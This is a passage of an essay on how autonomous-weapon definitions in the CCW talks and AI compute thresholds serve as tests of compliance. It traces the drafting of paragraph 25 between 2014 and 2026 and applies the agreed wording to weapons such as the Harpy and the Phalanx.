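# Definitions of Autonomous Weapons and Compute Thresholds for AI as Tests of Compliance

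## What a rule needs before anyone can check compliance with it

Governments that want to regulate a technology have to decide what their rules cover. Diplomats in Geneva have argued since 2014 over how to define a lethal autonomous weapon system, and two governments can read the same wording differently. Legislators writing rules for the largest AI models have often started from a number instead. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A numerical threshold may avoid disputes over wording, or it may replace them with disputes over how to count the operations and how developers keep the count low.

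A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is, roughly, a weapon system that can identify, select and engage (attack) a target without human intervention in those tasks. A person switches the weapon on, and sensor readings and a stored description of the target then determine what it strikes. The operator may therefore not know what it will attack, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A remotely operated drone can fall outside this description because its operator may make every targeting decision. A weapon can also be autonomous without using artificial intelligence.

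The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols include ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a text on autonomous weapons could become another. In 2013 the states parties, which now number 128, agreed to hold informal expert meetings. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists these meetings for 2014, 2015 and 2016. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over in 2017.

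The CCW works by consensus, so a text goes forward only if no state party objects. The group's mandate was to formulate "by consensus" a set of elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). Campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blame years of stalemate largely on states that used this procedure to block progress. The group did adopt its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, but the Review Conference in November extended the work by two years without opening negotiations on binding rules. Consensus also affects the wording, because a single government that dislikes a definition can refuse it or hold out until the text is loose enough to fit its own reading.

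The number in the AI rules is a count of floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal values until its outputs fit the training data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, counted as a given rule specifies. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute at which a legal consequence begins. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 317 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand such chips, running at full speed, would need less than twelve days.

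### Five links, and a speed limit

Checking compliance with a rule requires a criterion, its application to a case, a measurement, evidence that others can trust, and someone who decides. For a highway speed limit of 55 miles per hour, the criterion is the number itself. Applying it means settling whether the limit covers this vehicle on this stretch of road, since it may not cover a fire engine on call. A radar gun or camera measures the car's speed, with some margin of error. Evidence, such as a calibration record, lets someone who was not there rely on the reading. The police officer then decides whether the driver broke the limit, and a court decides if the driver objects.

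The figure of 55 fixes only the first link, though it does limit the officer's discretion. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses this limit as an example. The officer may determine how fast a car is going, but has no power to determine what speed is unlawful or to absolve someone who exceeded the limit for a good reason. In practice, officers have more discretion. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, observe that average speeds on American interstates are perhaps ten miles per hour above the limit and that police are unlikely to pursue drivers within that zone, so the limit drivers actually face is set at the last link.

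A legislature can also regulate without setting a figure. Montana once required daytime drivers to keep to a speed that was "reasonable and prudent", which Parchomovsky and Stein (2015), in *Catalogs*, cite as an example of what lawyers call a standard, as opposed to a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards, when it judges what somebody did. In his economic analysis, rules cost more to write and standards cost more to interpret and apply, so a rule is worth the extra cost of writing it when the same situation comes up often. People are also more likely to comply with the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires of them.

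That reasoning does not give a clear answer for frontier AI. The argument from frequency is weaker because only a few companies train the largest models, whereas millions of people drive every day. But a company about to spend heavily on a training run has good reason to want to know its duties beforehand. As for weapons, much of the law that already binds their users consists of standards. International humanitarian law requires parties to a conflict to avoid disproportionate civilian harm and to take feasible precautions, and nobody can tell in advance what "disproportionate" or "feasible" will mean in a particular attack.

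Whether a law is a rule or a standard doesn't depend on whether it uses numbers or words. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A definition of autonomous weapons would be a rule in his sense, since states would fix it in advance, but applying it could still take a good deal of judgement. A stock example in legal philosophy is the sign "No vehicles in the park". DeCew (1994), reviewing Schauer's book *Playing By the Rules*, asks what the sign means for roller blades and baby carriages, and doubts that the settled meaning of a word will always be as uncontroversial as Schauer needs it to be. The difficulty there is in the second link, because measuring a baby carriage more accurately wouldn't settle whether it counts as a vehicle.

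### What a proxy catches and what it misses

Numerical thresholds have a different weakness. Schauer calls the reason for having a rule its background justification. Only responsible drivers should drive, but officials cannot easily test for responsibility, so lawmakers use a generalisation instead and ban anyone under sixteen from driving. The ban is over-inclusive because it covers careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it leaves out reckless forty-year-olds. Age here is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Training compute is a proxy for dangerous capability in the same way. A model that takes an enormous amount of computation to train can be harmless, and a much smaller one may be dangerous.

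Schauer accepts such misfits because, on his account, a rule exists only to the extent that officials follow it even where it gives the wrong result, a property he calls entrenchment. An official who asks each time whether the applicant really is a responsible driver is judging case by case and using the age limit only as a rule of thumb. In DeCew's summary, Schauer thinks entrenchment gives society protection against biased, ignorant or confused officials and control over who holds the power to decide. It also makes compliance easier to check. A birth certificate can settle whether someone may drive only if officials go by age alone and don't also assess how responsible the applicant is.

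Officials can also correct a rule's over-inclusion more easily than its under-inclusion when they apply it. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Extending the rule to keep out bears and pigs seems a larger assertion of authority than letting in a well-behaved guide dog, because the rule never mentioned bears or pigs. Similarly, a regulator could excuse a harmless model above a compute threshold without much complaint, but a developer whose model fell below the threshold could fairly object to duties that the law gave no notice of. Under-inclusion is also the more worrying fault in a rule about dangerous models.

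### When states are the ones who must comply

The discussion so far has assumed a police force and a court to enforce the rule. Chayes and Chayes argue that states rarely violate treaties deliberately. They put ambiguous language first among the more common causes of noncompliance, ahead of a lack of capacity and the time that large changes take. Drafters fail to foresee some cases. When they foresee a dispute they cannot resolve, they may cover it with "a formula that can mean what each party wants it to mean". The temptation to do this must be considerable in a body that works by consensus.

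Their best example comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to place early-warning radars only "along the periphery" of their territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as four hundred kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the periphery, and the United States did not react. A later radar near Krasnoyarsk stood some seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the earlier silence had encouraged the choice of site. A limit in kilometres would have settled whether the radar was on the periphery, but it would not have addressed the other Soviet defence, which was that Krasnoyarsk tracked objects in space and so did not fall under the provision. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach.

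Chayes and Chayes doubt that more detail solves the problem of unclear rules. American negotiators came to favour longer and more exact arms agreements to leave less room for interpretation, but exactness, as in the American tax code, "generates loopholes", because a text that lists what it forbids seems to allow the rest. It is uncertain how much non-compliance stems from unclear wording. Chayes and Chayes start from the premise that nobody can verify empirically how well states comply in general, so their ranking of causes rests on experience and selected cases rather than a count.

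The treaties on oil pollution at sea are a clearer example of how little a precise numerical limit can achieve when violations are hard to measure and prove. From 1954, they limited how much oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage. Dissatisfied with compliance, the responsible international organisation tightened the limits, with only modest results, because it was so difficult to monitor what a captain discharged in mid-ocean. In 1978 it changed the criterion and required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which physically keep oil out of the ballast water. Shipping authorities could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and Chayes and Chayes put compliance with this requirement at close to 100 percent.

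A party may also be able to measure its own compliance without giving others any evidence of it. When the Reagan administration tested parts of a space-based missile defence, a legal unit in the Pentagon reviewed each proposed test against internal rules meant to keep it within the ABM Treaty. Chayes and Chayes report that the unit did this conscientiously. But its verdicts usually depended on power limits and other design features that outsiders could not necessarily observe, and the rules were secret, so the Soviet Union had only the testers' word that the tests complied. Some treaties provide outside evidence through inspections. Xinyuan Dai, who studies how treaty regimes organise information, gives the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspectors make both routine and special visits.

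Even when there is good evidence, states may disagree about who decides whether it shows a violation. They can take a dispute over a treaty's meaning to a tribunal if they all consent, but they generally cannot be compelled to. The United States maintained that, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, other parties could discuss a compliance question but each state made the final decision. *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* predicts instead that governments will treat decisions by the convention's organs as legally authoritative, and cites as a precedent resolutions that the governing body of the International Atomic Energy Agency passed in 1991 and 1993.

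### Triggers, limits and the two cases

Most compute thresholds in current law are triggers, meaning that duties begin above a certain value. Unlike exceeding a speed limit, exceeding one of these thresholds is not in itself a breach. A shop whose turnover passes the level for tax registration breaks the law only if it then fails to register. Under such a rule, a developer may likewise train a model of any size, provided it carries out the duties that follow. To find a breach, an inspector must establish both that the developer crossed the threshold and that it neglected a duty. If compute is undercounted and a model seems to fall below the threshold, the model never comes up for inspection.

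A definition in words can also work as a trigger. For example, the coalition Stop Killer Robots wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. A weapon that met the general definition would fall under such a legal instrument but would not be unlawful for that reason alone. Further tests would determine whether a state could use it.

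Set side by side, the two cases put different demands on each link.

| Link | Autonomous weapons | Compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Words about what a weapon does without a person | A number of operations |
| Application | Whether this weapon, in this mode of use, fits the words | Which computation belongs to this model |
| Measurement | What the operator did and what the machine did | A count or an estimate of operations |
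| Evidence | Software, logs and orders, often secret | The developer's technical and business records |
| Decision | Each state for itself, unless a treaty creates a body | A regulator, and then a court |

The weapons definitions and compute thresholds differ in more than precision. The weapons debate concerns how a system functions and how people use it, and both can change. A crew might approve every strike one day and leave the same weapon to run unattended the next. Anews notes that publicly available information does not always establish how far a human took part in an individual attack. Training compute is an input to development, so later use of a model does not change how many operations the developer has already performed to train it.

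Rival armed forces have to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, and each has reasons to hide what its systems can do. Compute thresholds, by contrast, are mostly set in domestic law or, in Europe, EU law. A legislature can adopt one over the objections of the companies it binds, and regulators and courts have legal powers over those companies. If a compute threshold turns out to be easier to check than a definition of autonomous weapons, the reason may be those powers more than the use of a number. Earlier limits on missiles and other arms offer a better comparison on this point, because rival militaries agreed on numbers with no court above them.

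## How states have tried to define lethal autonomous weapons since 2014

When diplomats first met in Geneva in May 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, the United States and the United Kingdom already had very different definitions. The American definition depended on what a weapon does after it is activated, while the British one depended on whether a machine understands what its commander wants to achieve, which no weapon then in service did. In September 2026, the CCW's group of experts adopted a definition much closer to the American one than to most other governments' proposals.

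### Whose weapons count as autonomous

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. A United States submission to the United Nations quotes the directive's definition, which covers any weapon that "can select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from its operator. Weapons that an operator supervises and can override also count. The directive applies to guided munitions that can select targets automatically, and to both lethal and non-lethal force, according to the text that CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, published with comments. It exempts mines. US policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, and the main consequence of the label is an extra review by senior officials.

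The directive separately defines semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets a person has selected. The same weapon can fall into either category depending on how it is used. The United States' statement to the CCW group, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), describes a missile that can recognise and attack enemy tanks. If the operator picks out a tank and fires at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator fires the missile to loiter over an area and find a tank by itself, it could count as autonomous.

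British doctrine from 2011 defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action on that basis. Anything less capable was "automated", so a weapon could find and strike targets without human supervision and still not count as autonomous. In 2018 a House of Lords committee criticised the definition as out of step with those of other governments. By 2026 British delegates in Geneva were debating the same functions as other delegations, namely identifying, selecting and engaging a target.

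China also defined these weapons narrowly, but in a different way. Its 2018 paper to the group listed five characteristics: a lethal payload, no human control throughout a task, no means of stopping the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to learn from its surroundings beyond what people expect of it. A weapon had to have all five, so any weapon that people could stop after it started fell outside the definition. Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so a government that supported a ban on this class would give up very little. In 2022 China proposed two classes instead. "Unacceptable" systems had much the same five characteristics, while "acceptable" systems could be highly autonomous as long as people kept control and could suspend them at any time. This brought many more weapons into the discussion, but only as weapons that states could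 keep using.

Russian papers to the group described a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned technical device, other than ordnance, that carries out combat or support missions without any operator involvement. The exception for ordnance seems to exclude missiles and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. A state could also keep a larger system outside the definition by giving an operator some part in the mission.

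The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and attends the talks as an observer, has the broadest definition, which covers any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, including mines. In November 2026, however, it urged states to prohibit only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, as reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). How much a definition would constrain a state therefore depends on the rule attached to it.

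| Definition | Test | Weapons it takes in | Weapons it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | Selects and engages targets after activation without further intervention | Supervised weapons that an operator can override; non-lethal weapons | Weapons that engage only targets an operator selected; mines |
| United Kingdom, 2011 doctrine | Understands higher-level intent and chooses a course of action | Hypothetical future systems | Everything in service |
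| China, 2018 | Five characteristics together | A self-learning, indiscriminate weapon that nobody can stop | Any weapon with a working off switch |
| Russia | Unmanned device other than ordnance, with no operator involved | Uncrewed vehicles that fight alone | Munitions; systems in which an operator takes part |
| ICRC | Selects and applies force to targets without human intervention | Mines; air defences in automatic mode | Remotely operated weapons |

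People who describe such weapons differently can also disagree about whether they are already common. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that lethal autonomous weapons were not yet in widespread development. Six months later, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that countries were already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force against them. Both may be right, because the Research Service's description requires a weapon to identify a target independently, while the Tribune's requires only that it select one.

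### Two years of redrafting

In 2024, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group, proposed a single draft, which delegates called the rolling text, and he kept revising it. He said in a United Nations transcript that the group had thirty days of formal meetings over three years and many informal consultations. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list kept by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, shows six full or partial versions between November 2024 and September 2025. The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation that accepted one paragraph could still withdraw its agreement if it disliked another.

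The central phrase changed as follows.

| Date | Central wording |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | A system that "can select and engage a target" |
| 18 December 2025 | A system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" |
| 5 June 2026 | The same verbs, with "functionally integrated" now describing the technological components |
| 31 August 2026 | Components that "operate together to identify, select and engage a target with lethal force" |
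| 4 September 2026 | A system that "is capable of" these functions, in the chair's account |

The chair dropped "identify" from the definition in May 2025 and restored it in December. Identifying an object means establishing what it is, and selecting it means choosing it for attack. Suppose an analyst has marked twelve vehicles as hostile and a drone chooses which of them to strike. The drone selects and engages the targets, but a person identified them. The drone fits the May 2025 wording but arguably falls outside the December wording, which requires the machine to identify, select and engage. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, reports that delegates at the September 2025 session discussed a revised version of this part of the text and, the next day, new wording from the ICRC on the critical functions. Other lawyers attach less weight to the word "identify". The Lieber Institute's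 *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats selection as the core of the definition.

The "and" between the verbs also narrows the definition. With "or", a weapon that only identified targets, while a person did the shooting, would have counted as autonomous. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress would instead classify a weapon as semi-autonomous even if it acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets by itself, as long as it is intended to engage only targets a human operator has selected.

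When the group met for its last session on 31 August 2026, states still disagreed about several words, including the phrase "functionally integrated". Mexico wanted to keep it because the parts of an autonomous weapon may be in different machines, such as software on one platform that chooses the target for a launcher on another. The United Kingdom objected that the phrase had no understood meaning. Australia didn't think the text should cover software that merely gives information to a weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair replaced the phrase with "operate together", and most delegations that commented accepted this.

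His redraft had also dropped the word "can", and Ireland, Russia and the United Kingdom all asked him to restore it. With "can", the definition covers any system able to attack, whatever its builders intended, while "operate together to" might cover only systems built for that purpose. India had earlier proposed "designed to", and China now wanted to limit the class to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". The Chinese delegate gave the example of a device that marks targets or lights up a battlefield, which might kill somebody in extreme circumstances but which China did not consider the kind of weapon the group set out to regulate.

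The chair rejected a design test because armed forces often use weapons for something other than their original purpose. His example was the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved highly effective against tanks. He added that a designer's intentions are not always clear. This also matters for checking compliance, because an inspector can test what a weapon does but would need design documents, or its makers' word, to establish what they built it for.

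Lethality was a harder problem. The word "lethal" is in the group's mandate, but Panama's delegate pointed out that it has no legal basis in humanitarian law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death. By December 2025 the drafters had worked out a compromise that kept "lethal" in the name and added a sub-paragraph under which a system still counts if it can be used without killing anyone, for instance to destroy equipment. South Korea and Australia then supported adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence. Panama, Cuba, Austria and Nigeria objected that this contradicted the compromise. Panama and Russia, which rarely agree on this subject, both asked what the phrase meant, and the chair answered that he needed it to get consensus.

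### When a person chooses the target

The group also had to decide when a human choice excludes a weapon from the characterization. Under the December 2025 text, a system was not excluded just because an operator had set the parameters of its targets. By August, the draft also excluded systems when the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

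Ireland's delegate called the exclusion a loophole, because the operator's original judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the larger the area it covers. Brazil suggested that the exclusion should account for time and circumstances, so the chair's redraft also required the attackers to determine "the moment of engagement". Singapore replied that nobody who launches a missile or a torpedo at a moving target knows exactly when it will hit. The United Kingdom preferred "circumstances of engagement" for the same reason.

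Delegates also argued over where to put the word "specific". Bangladesh and several others wanted "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have chosen every member of the group. The chair wanted "a specific group of targets", explaining that the other order would treat each member as an individual target and make the word "group" superfluous. Mexico proposed deleting "group", arguing that the exclusion should not apply where people had "merely defined the universe" from which the system selects.

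### Paragraph 25 and the chair's reading of it

The characterization is in paragraph 25 of the final report, which UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. On 4 September, before the group adopted the report, the chair read out the understandings on which the group had proceeded. The United Nations transcript of his statement was generated by speech-recognition software and is not an official record. Delegates also still had work to do on the report that evening, so the transcript is a guide to paragraph 25 but may not match its adopted wording exactly.

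The chair read the words "is capable of" as applying to everything that follows, "including the manner of engagement". The quoted phrase suggests that the text still referred to lethal force or something similar. On his reading, a system counts because of its capability, whatever its intended purpose or primary function. He recorded that the group had considered proposals to use those other criteria and had not adopted them, which ruled out the Chinese and Indian suggestions. He also read the main sentence together with the sub-paragraph on non-lethal use, so a system with the necessary capability is included even if a particular use of it kills nobody.

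He then explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If they only name a category and the system decides which objects belong to it, the characterization still covers the system. By this reading, the twelve marked vehicles in the earlier example would be a specific group, so the characterization would not cover the drone. It would cover a drone ordered to attack any armoured vehicle in a valley.

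The chair told delegates that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", but the paragraph's exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. The American tank-hunting missile has the same capability in both of its uses, though a person chooses the specific tank in only one. An inspector applying the paragraph would need to examine the missile and find out how its crew had used it.

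No delegation disputed the chair's account when he invited comments. The report is not a treaty, but if it were, lawyers could cite his statement as evidence of what the drafters of paragraph 25 meant. France's delegate had reminded colleagues the day before that the group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the 128 states parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons. Czechia's delegate had said more modestly during the debate that the text was meant to identify the systems under discussion and was neither a final nor a legal definition.

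Sub-paragraph C also allows for future changes. Its December 2025 version allowed both modifying the characterization and excluding certain types of systems altogether. Türkiye relied on the sub-paragraph in September, when its delegate stated for the record that paragraph 25 is descriptive and does not prejudge later understandings. She also said that Türkiye takes "must" in the report to reflect only obligations that each state already has. In Türkiye's view, the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standards and do not require constant control of a weapon, and nothing in the report obliges a state to share source code or training data. Türkiye also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument.

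The refusal to share source code would matter to anyone trying to verify compliance, as would several changes the group made to the rest of the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the group removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A requirement that a system's decisions be traceable would have given investigators records to examine after an attack. The chair also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

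### Elaborating an instrument without negotiating one

Countries that wanted a treaty hoped that the Seventh Review Conference would use the September report as the basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating, of which 70 were parties to the CCW and so could take part in the decision. They were a majority of the 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus. The conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November with a mandate for two more years of work.

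The governmental experts are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. They may recommend a binding protocol, but the conference did not require them to. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the participants settled on "develop". The same report, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement.

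Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The General Assembly decides by vote, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution there.

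### Why agreement took twelve years

One explanation for the long delay is that the concept is hard to define. Another is that the lack of an agreed definition helps governments that oppose a treaty, because they can argue that states should not regulate what they have not defined. Austin Wyatt allows for both in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, where he blames "political and practical issues" for the group's failure to produce a definition. He considers the definition one of the major obstacles to an international response.

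The August debate supports the view that the wording was difficult to settle. Austria and Mexico, which wanted stronger rules, disputed it as closely as anyone. If delegates had raised problems of wording only to obstruct, the objections would probably have come mostly from opponents of regulation. Ireland and Russia both wanted "can", for different reasons, and Ireland's delegate doubted that watertight language existed. Singapore's point about torpedoes was about how such weapons work.

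These disputes, however, were mostly about borderline cases. The Pentagon had already written the central idea, "select and engage", into its directive in 2012, and the ICRC, which disagrees with the Pentagon about a treaty, came to use much the same idea. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) described a "predominant view" of the definition nine months before the group adopted one. States also do not have to settle a definition before they start negotiating. Mexico argued that they could clarify the characterization during negotiations, and the states that banned cluster munitions in 2008 settled their definition during the treaty talks.

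American officials long held that the group did not need a working definition, because humanitarian law applies to every weapon. In their submission to the United Nations, they later conceded that states disagreed about what the talks should produce because they had not agreed on what the weapons are. This admission is evidence for the first explanation, although one of the most powerful participants had for years seen no need to settle the definition.

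Some states are said to have preferred delay, and there is direct evidence of their aims but less of their tactics. Russia's delegate told the conference's preparatory committee that he saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Türkiye was just as plain about its reservations over a binding instrument. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, accuses Russia and the United States of weakening the September report. Austria gave a similar account without naming any states, complaining that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

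The September agreement is some evidence against the strongest version of this second explanation. Any opponent of a treaty could have blocked paragraph 25, but none did. They accepted a characterization based on capability, which covers more weapons than China's or Russia's earlier definitions. They gave up little by doing so, however. Le Poidevin (2026) had reported in March, in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, that the group was considering a non-binding text, and sub-paragraph C allows states to change the characterization later.

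The November conference is the better test of whether the missing definition was the main obstacle to a treaty. If it was, adopting a definition should have made negotiations easier to accept. Instead, the opponents objected to the word "negotiate" eleven weeks after they had agreed on what the weapons were. Opposition to binding rules therefore explains the lack of a treaty better than the difficulty of defining the weapons does. That difficulty explains much of the redrafting and probably most of the sub-paragraphs. However, eleven weeks is a short time for governments to change their policies, and a state might honestly regard a provisional definition as too weak a basis for binding law.

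China and India, which wanted less regulation, asked for extra conditions that would have made the definition narrower and in some respects more exact, so it is not quite right to accuse them of vagueness. The vaguer phrases came from the effort to reach agreement. Delegates had argued for days about what "specific group of targets" meant, but the phrase still went into the paragraph, and the chair had to explain it aloud before they could adopt the report.

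## Applying the agreed wording to actual weapons

The chair's explanation narrowed what paragraph 25 can mean, but two honest observers who knew the same facts might still classify a weapon differently. They could disagree about what the system can do, or about whether people had determined its specific target or only described a kind of target.

*Target profiles* (Moyes, 2020) describes an analysis step between a weapon's sensors and its use of force, in which a computer checks whether the sensor data meet certain conditions. These usually include a match with a target profile, a stored pattern such as a radar's signal or a vehicle's appearance.

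### Four weapons

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that hunts for radars, and the SPICE-250 is an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise targets through its camera. The Phalanx is a gun that defends warships at close range. The fourth case is a hypothetical loitering munition whose operator must confirm each strike, although its software could run without confirmation.

| Weapon | What people fix beforehand | What the machine then does | Words that decide |
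|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Search area, library of radar signals, how close a match must be | Finds a radar, checks the match, attacks | "Identify"; "specific group of targets" |
| SPICE-250 with automatic target recognition | Types of target, policy on secondary targets | Finds and follows an object that fits, strikes it | "Specific" target |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | What counts as a threat, when the mode is on | Everything from search to firing | "Select"; "lethal force" |
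| Munition that waits for confirmation | Target profile and search area; later, approval of each strike | Finds and proposes targets, strikes after approval | "Is capable of"; "determine" |

A crew can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any radar is. The Harpy circles, listens for radar signals and compares them with its signal library, then dives at the source of any signal that matches. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, explains in his Lieber Institute article that people have already judged active hostile radars to be military objectives, but the weapon selects the individual radar.

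The two observers should therefore agree that paragraph 25 covers the Harpy, unless they disagree about what "identify" means. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) finds at least five meanings of the word in the Geneva debates, ranging from detecting an object with a sensor to classifying a target as lawful to attack. The Harpy matches signals to a profile but makes no legal judgement, so an observer who took "identify" in the legal sense could say it lacks one of the three required functions. In September 2025 delegates discussed a definition that would have settled this in favour of matching, but the December text left it out. The legal reading is still hard to defend, because paragraph 25 expressly covers systems whose target characteristics people have set in advance.

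The SPICE-250 leaves more of the classification to its software, which learns the features of a type of target before the strike and searches for them in the seeker's images. Those features are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, and the weapon must also track the object from detection to impact. The characterization covers the weapon if the crew sends it to find any rocket launcher of a certain type, but the exclusion applies if they have chosen a particular launcher and the software only helps the bomb hit it.

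The users also set a policy on secondary targets. If they choose a launcher but let the bomb find another when the first has gone, they have determined the first target but not its replacement, so the bomb's classification could change during flight.

The Phalanx gun has been in service since 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. It searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats, then assesses whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during that sequence. It seems clearly autonomous. The United Kingdom argued in 2018 that such a gun detects targets by parameters its controller has set and cannot both detect and select them by its own reasoning. That position is hard to maintain under the chair's reading, which does not require a system to reason about the category from which it picks its targets.

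The gun mostly fires at missiles, which have nobody on board, but it can also fire at crewed aircraft. Under paragraph 25, a lethal system still counts when somebody uses it only to destroy objects. China's proposed test, whether the designers primarily meant the system to kill people, would probably have excluded the gun. According to a United Nations transcript, Czechia's delegate warned against readings that would automatically include missile defences and other defensive systems that must react very quickly. On the chair's reading, a defensive purpose makes no difference to whether a system counts.

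The munition that waits for confirmation is the hardest of the four to classify. It finds a vehicle that fits its profile, shows the operator an image and strikes only after approval, but a change of setting would let it strike without approval. One observer could say that the characterization covers it because it "is capable of" all three functions, and another could say that the exclusion applies because the operator determined the specific target.

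The second observer has the better argument about an attack that the operator actually controlled. An exclusion would be pointless if it applied only to systems that did not meet the main description anyway. But it is unclear how much an operator must do to "determine" a target. Sari reports a concern that a system could fall outside the characterization because a person rubber-stamps its proposals. An operator who studies each image and often refuses has plainly made a choice, but one who has two seconds and always approves may not have, and the wording does not specify where the line between them falls.

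### A group that people chose, or a category

Weapons that work in much the same way can be classified differently depending on whether they are fired at a specific target or a category of targets. The American HARM missile, like the Harpy, homes in on radar emissions. Sari uses it as the classic example of a weapon that does not select its target, because its crew fires it at a radar they have already identified and the missile only refines the point of impact. He adds that if a crew widens a homing weapon's settings to let it attack any target of a given class within a search area, the weapon begins to resemble one that selects its own targets.

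The phrase "specific group of targets" is harder to apply. Suppose reconnaissance has found an air-defence battery with four radars, and a crew launches four Harpys at it. On the chair's reading, the battery is a specific group because people chose that particular formation, and it does not matter which munition hits which radar. If the order is instead to attack any hostile radar in the valley, people have specified only a category of target, and the Harpys select the individual radars.

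The two written orders are easy to tell apart, but the crew might load the same signal library and search area for both. If a fifth radar of the same type arrived after launch, a Harpy would have no obvious way to distinguish it from the battery's radars and could attack it, even though nobody had chosen it. Bangladesh's delegate had warned that the chair's word order might let a system identify individual targets within a broader category. Under that wording, someone who read the orders and someone who examined the munition's settings could reach different conclusions about the same attack.

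### Who selects, and when a person must assess the attack

Sari thinks these problems arise because delegates treated selection as a single act. In NATO doctrine it is a series of filters. Political leaders approve the types of target, and analysts locate and describe possible targets. Other staff check the intelligence and whether each target is lawful, and commanders then rank the targets. Just before the attack, the people carrying it out confirm that the object is the approved target. When there is no time for the full procedure, they apply similar criteria in a shorter form.

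No weapon in the field performs this whole process, and a weapon sent against a preselected target performs none of the selection. The systems that matter fall between these two cases. Sari therefore thinks it is more useful to ask which tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the machine than to argue about whether "and" or "or" should join the verbs. He proposed dropping "identify" and using "select" broadly enough to include it, but the group kept all three verbs. Under his proposal, a token human contribution to one function would no longer have excluded a system from the characterization.

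His analysis also has consequences for the law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives. Sari divides this duty into four parts:

- gathering information about the target;
- assessing how reliable the information is;
- deciding whether the target is lawful to attack;
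- establishing that the particular object about to be struck is that target.

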